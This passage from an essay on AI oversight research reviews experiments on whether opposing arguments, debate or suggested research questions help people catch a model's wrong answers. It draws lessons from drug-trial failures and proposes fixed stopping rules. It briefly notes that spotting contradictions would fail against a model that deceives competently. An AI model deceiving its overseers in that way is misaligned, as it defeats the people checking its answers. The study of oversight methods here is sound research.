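The arguments did affect people's judgement. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability a person gives to that answer. The average shift was 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them. For someone who started at 50%, the average shift would lead to 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

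But accuracy didn't clearly improve. People who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its direct answers. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average, probably because they reduced people's confidence in a model that was usually right.

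This resembles the FAAH trial, in which the drug changed the biochemistry but not the pain, but the oversight experiment was much less able to detect a benefit. With 384 answers per group, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. A benefit near the top of that range would be very useful.

Overall accuracy was also a poor measure of how well the arguments helped people notice when the model was wrong, which was their purpose. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments had helped people correct an extra 16 of every 100 wrong answers and done no harm elsewhere, overall accuracy would have risen by just 4 points.

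When the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs testing in a new experiment, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges in open debate. General distrust of the model could produce the same gain, but it should also make people reject more of the model's right answers, which the researchers didn't find.

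The transcripts give some idea of how people caught errors. In 72 cases, a person reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't need to catch anything. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently.

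### Research questions that didn't help

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people more time and a way to check facts. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to test its answer.

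The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Because each person answered many questions, the 95% interval is narrow, running from about 3 points worse with the list to 1 point better. The lists as written therefore almost certainly had no useful effect on average accuracy.

The questions left plenty of room for improvement. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, although two others scored 50% and 58%.

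The lists were a weak form of help. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The lists also seem to have made people doubt the model in the wrong cases. People who had them moved less towards the model's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong.

In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. People may have confirmed a true detail in the explanation and then trusted the conclusion more. If so, a useful protocol may have to start before the judge sees the model's answer.

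Motivation could also have affected the result. Among the first 67 people, those with the lists did slightly worse than those without (p = 0.027). For the other 39, the researchers added a bonus for each correct answer and relaxed the rules on research time, and there was no clear difference between people with and without the lists. But the second group was smaller, and the researchers had changed several things at once, so we can't tell why the two groups' results differed.

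### How much these experiments count against the ideas

| Condition | FAAH drug | Opposing arguments | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted as intended | Yes, on the enzyme | Partly: people deferred less | No: they deferred less only when the model was right |
| Adequate dose | Probably | Doubtful: one short case for each side | Doubtful: most suggestions were weak |
| Room to improve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
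| Able to detect a benefit | Yes, naproxen worked | Not a moderate one | Precise, but with no known form of help to compare |
| Similar versions failed | In other kinds of pain | Mixed results for debate | Not tested |

The opposing-arguments experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate. It tested a single round of arguments without rebuttals, and it used a model that is now very old. The improvement on questions the model got wrong is a reason to run a larger experiment with more of them.

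The research-questions experiment is strong evidence against giving people those particular lists. It is much weaker evidence about whether good research guidance could help, because most of the guidance wasn't good. A team could test that by asking experts to write the lists. If people still didn't improve, that would count against the idea itself.

Both experiments also used two-option questions, which limits how far a failure or a success would generalize to other tasks. A judge who sees a case for each answer has seen every possibility, and can choose one answer after finding a flaw in the other. Someone checking a research plan or a long program doesn't have a short list of alternatives that is sure to include the right one. Opposing arguments might be more useful for these tasks, because an unaided judge has less to go on, or less useful, because both arguments might be wrong.

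### Gains that came from what people already knew

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment seems to point the other way, since people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. A reanalysis of those data in *Confirmation bias* makes the result less encouraging. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the assistant. A replication showed the same pattern.

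This fits a very simple strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the assistant's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 25% of a set of four-option questions and has to guess the others, while the assistant is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone would score about 44%. Together, they would score:

$$
0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.775
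$$

The person and the assistant together score 7.5 points higher than the assistant alone, although the person never checked the assistant's work. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would add only 1.25 points. The benefit depends on people knowing answers that the assistant gets wrong, so it shrinks as assistants improve.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They probably talked longer about questions they found hard and would have got more of those wrong anyway. The strategy also doesn't easily explain the gains on questions about stories, where people could consult the text. But the reanalysis shows that a positive result needs some of the same checks as a null result, because a team that only measures accuracy can mistake well-placed deference for oversight.

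### The opposite error

A team that always finds another fault in its experiments will never abandon an idea. The best-known example is the trials of Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid, and experts still disagree about how to interpret the results.

For about two decades, developers tested drugs meant to prevent amyloid from forming or to clear it, and almost all of them failed. Supporters could usually give a plausible reason. Some trials had enrolled people with no amyloid in their brains, and some drugs had removed very little of it. Treatment may also have started too late, because amyloid accumulates for many years before symptoms appear.

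Eli Lilly's antibody solanezumab failed in people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, then in people with mild disease and confirmed amyloid, and finally in people who had amyloid but no symptoms. Each later trial had a sensible rationale, but a company can keep running trials for as long as it can think of new groups of patients to test.

Aducanumab, another antibody, caused more controversy. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of the same design after an interim analysis predicted failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe how the company then found a significant benefit among patients on the highest dose and revived the drug. But the high dose slowed decline by 22% in only one of the trials, and did no better than placebo in the other.

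Biogen argued that too few patients in the unsuccessful trial had received the full dose for long enough. Critics replied that the company had chosen this explanation after seeing the results. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted to accept the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021 because it removed amyloid, an effect the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

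By then, lecanemab had produced a clearer result. Its developers, Eisai and Biogen, tested it in almost 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's and confirmed amyloid. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale and those on placebo by 1.66. The drug had slowed decline by 0.45 points, or 27%. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling visible on scans, though most had no symptoms from it.

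On one reading, this vindicates the people who persisted. They had said that earlier trials enrolled the wrong patients and tested drugs that removed too little amyloid, and when a trial corrected both faults, the drug slowed decline. So did donanemab, another antibody that removes a lot of amyloid. If developers had given up after the first few failures, they would have abandoned a correct idea, as they nearly did with interleukin-5 in asthma.

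On the other reading, the idea largely failed. Lecanemab removes most of the amyloid, yet patients continue to get worse almost as fast as before. Many doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. If amyloid were the main cause of decline in people who already have symptoms, removing it should have helped much more. Testing the idea also used money and trial volunteers that could have gone to other ideas.

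The lecanemab trial supports the claim that removing amyloid slows the disease a little, but counts against the claim that removing it is enough to stop the disease once symptoms have appeared. Developers who had written down how much benefit they expected would have found it harder to move from the larger claim to the smaller one. An oversight team likewise chooses between claiming that debate adds 2 points to a judge's accuracy and claiming that it lets a weak judge supervise a much stronger model.

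### Why failing projects continue

People who have spent years on a project have reasons to keep believing in it. Their reputations and jobs may depend on it, and stopping makes the money already spent look wasted. Companies can give them another reason, as AstraZeneca did when it assessed teams by how many compounds they had in testing.

Companies also have a good reason to be reluctant to drop a drug. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that nobody may ever find out if a company drops a drug wrongly, whereas later trials or regulators may catch the mistake of continuing with one.

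This argument for persistence is weaker in oversight research, which has no equivalent of a drug regulator. If a team keeps adjusting a protocol until it gets a good result, developers may adopt it without anyone else testing whether it works. A useless protocol has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in one experiment, a 7% chance of doing so at least once in three, and a 22% chance in ten.

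### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Drug developers limit this problem by deciding in advance when to stop a trial. Fleishaker and colleagues, for example, planned to recruit 114 people for a trial of maraviroc, and expected response rates of 55% on the drug and 30% on placebo. When about half the participants had finished, a committee at the company would compare the groups, and the trial would stop unless maraviroc was at least 4.5 percentage points ahead.

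At the interim analysis, 23.7% of patients on maraviroc and 23.8% on placebo had responded, so Pfizer ended the trial. The final analysis, which included patients who had joined in the meantime, also showed no significant benefit. Pfizer's researchers reported stopping the FAAH trial at an interim analysis too, but the company recorded in the trial register that it didn't end early.

A stopping rule can also end a trial too soon. Biogen's interim analysis of aducanumab combined data from both trials on the assumption that they would have similar results, but the results differed. A team should therefore write down its rule's assumptions and work out how often the rule would reject a method that works.

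Suppose a team wants to test whether debate helps an AI judge assess solutions to physics problems. The judge is right 75% of the time when it sees only the solution, and the team decides that a gain of less than 5 points wouldn't be worth the cost. It could commit itself to the following rule:

1. **Before the experiment.** The critic must be at least 10 points better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge must also improve when it gets an honest critique from a model that knows the answer. If either test fails, the team repairs the set-up and draws no conclusion about debate.
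2. **Halfway.** The full experiment has 1,200 judgements with debate and 1,200 without. The team stops after half of them if debate hasn't raised accuracy at all, and counts the result against debate.
3. **At the end.** The result counts against debate if the 95% interval excludes a gain of 5 points, and in favour if the whole interval is above zero and still includes 5 points. If the interval includes both zero and 5, the team may double the sample once.
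4. **Repairs.** The team may change the protocol and try again at most twice. Each time, it must name a fault that it has measured, predict what the repair will change, and use new problems.
5. **Giving up.** After two results against debate with different families of models, the team drops debate for this kind of problem. It reopens the question only if a new critic's advantage over the judge is at least 10 points larger than before.

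If debate adds 5 points, the halfway check will wrongly end the experiment only about 2% of the time. If debate adds nothing, the check will end it half the time, and the full rule will lead to a verdict against debate at least 80% of the time. Limiting repairs to two keeps the chance that a useless protocol succeeds by luck to roughly 7%.

Choosing the numbers before seeing any results matters more than their exact values. The team could reasonably allow more repairs for a protocol with strong theoretical support, or require a larger gain from an expensive one. It should also track how often the judge accepts wrong solutions. If the team wants a lower rate to count as a success, it has to include that in the rule with a separate threshold, and test enough wrong solutions to measure the change.
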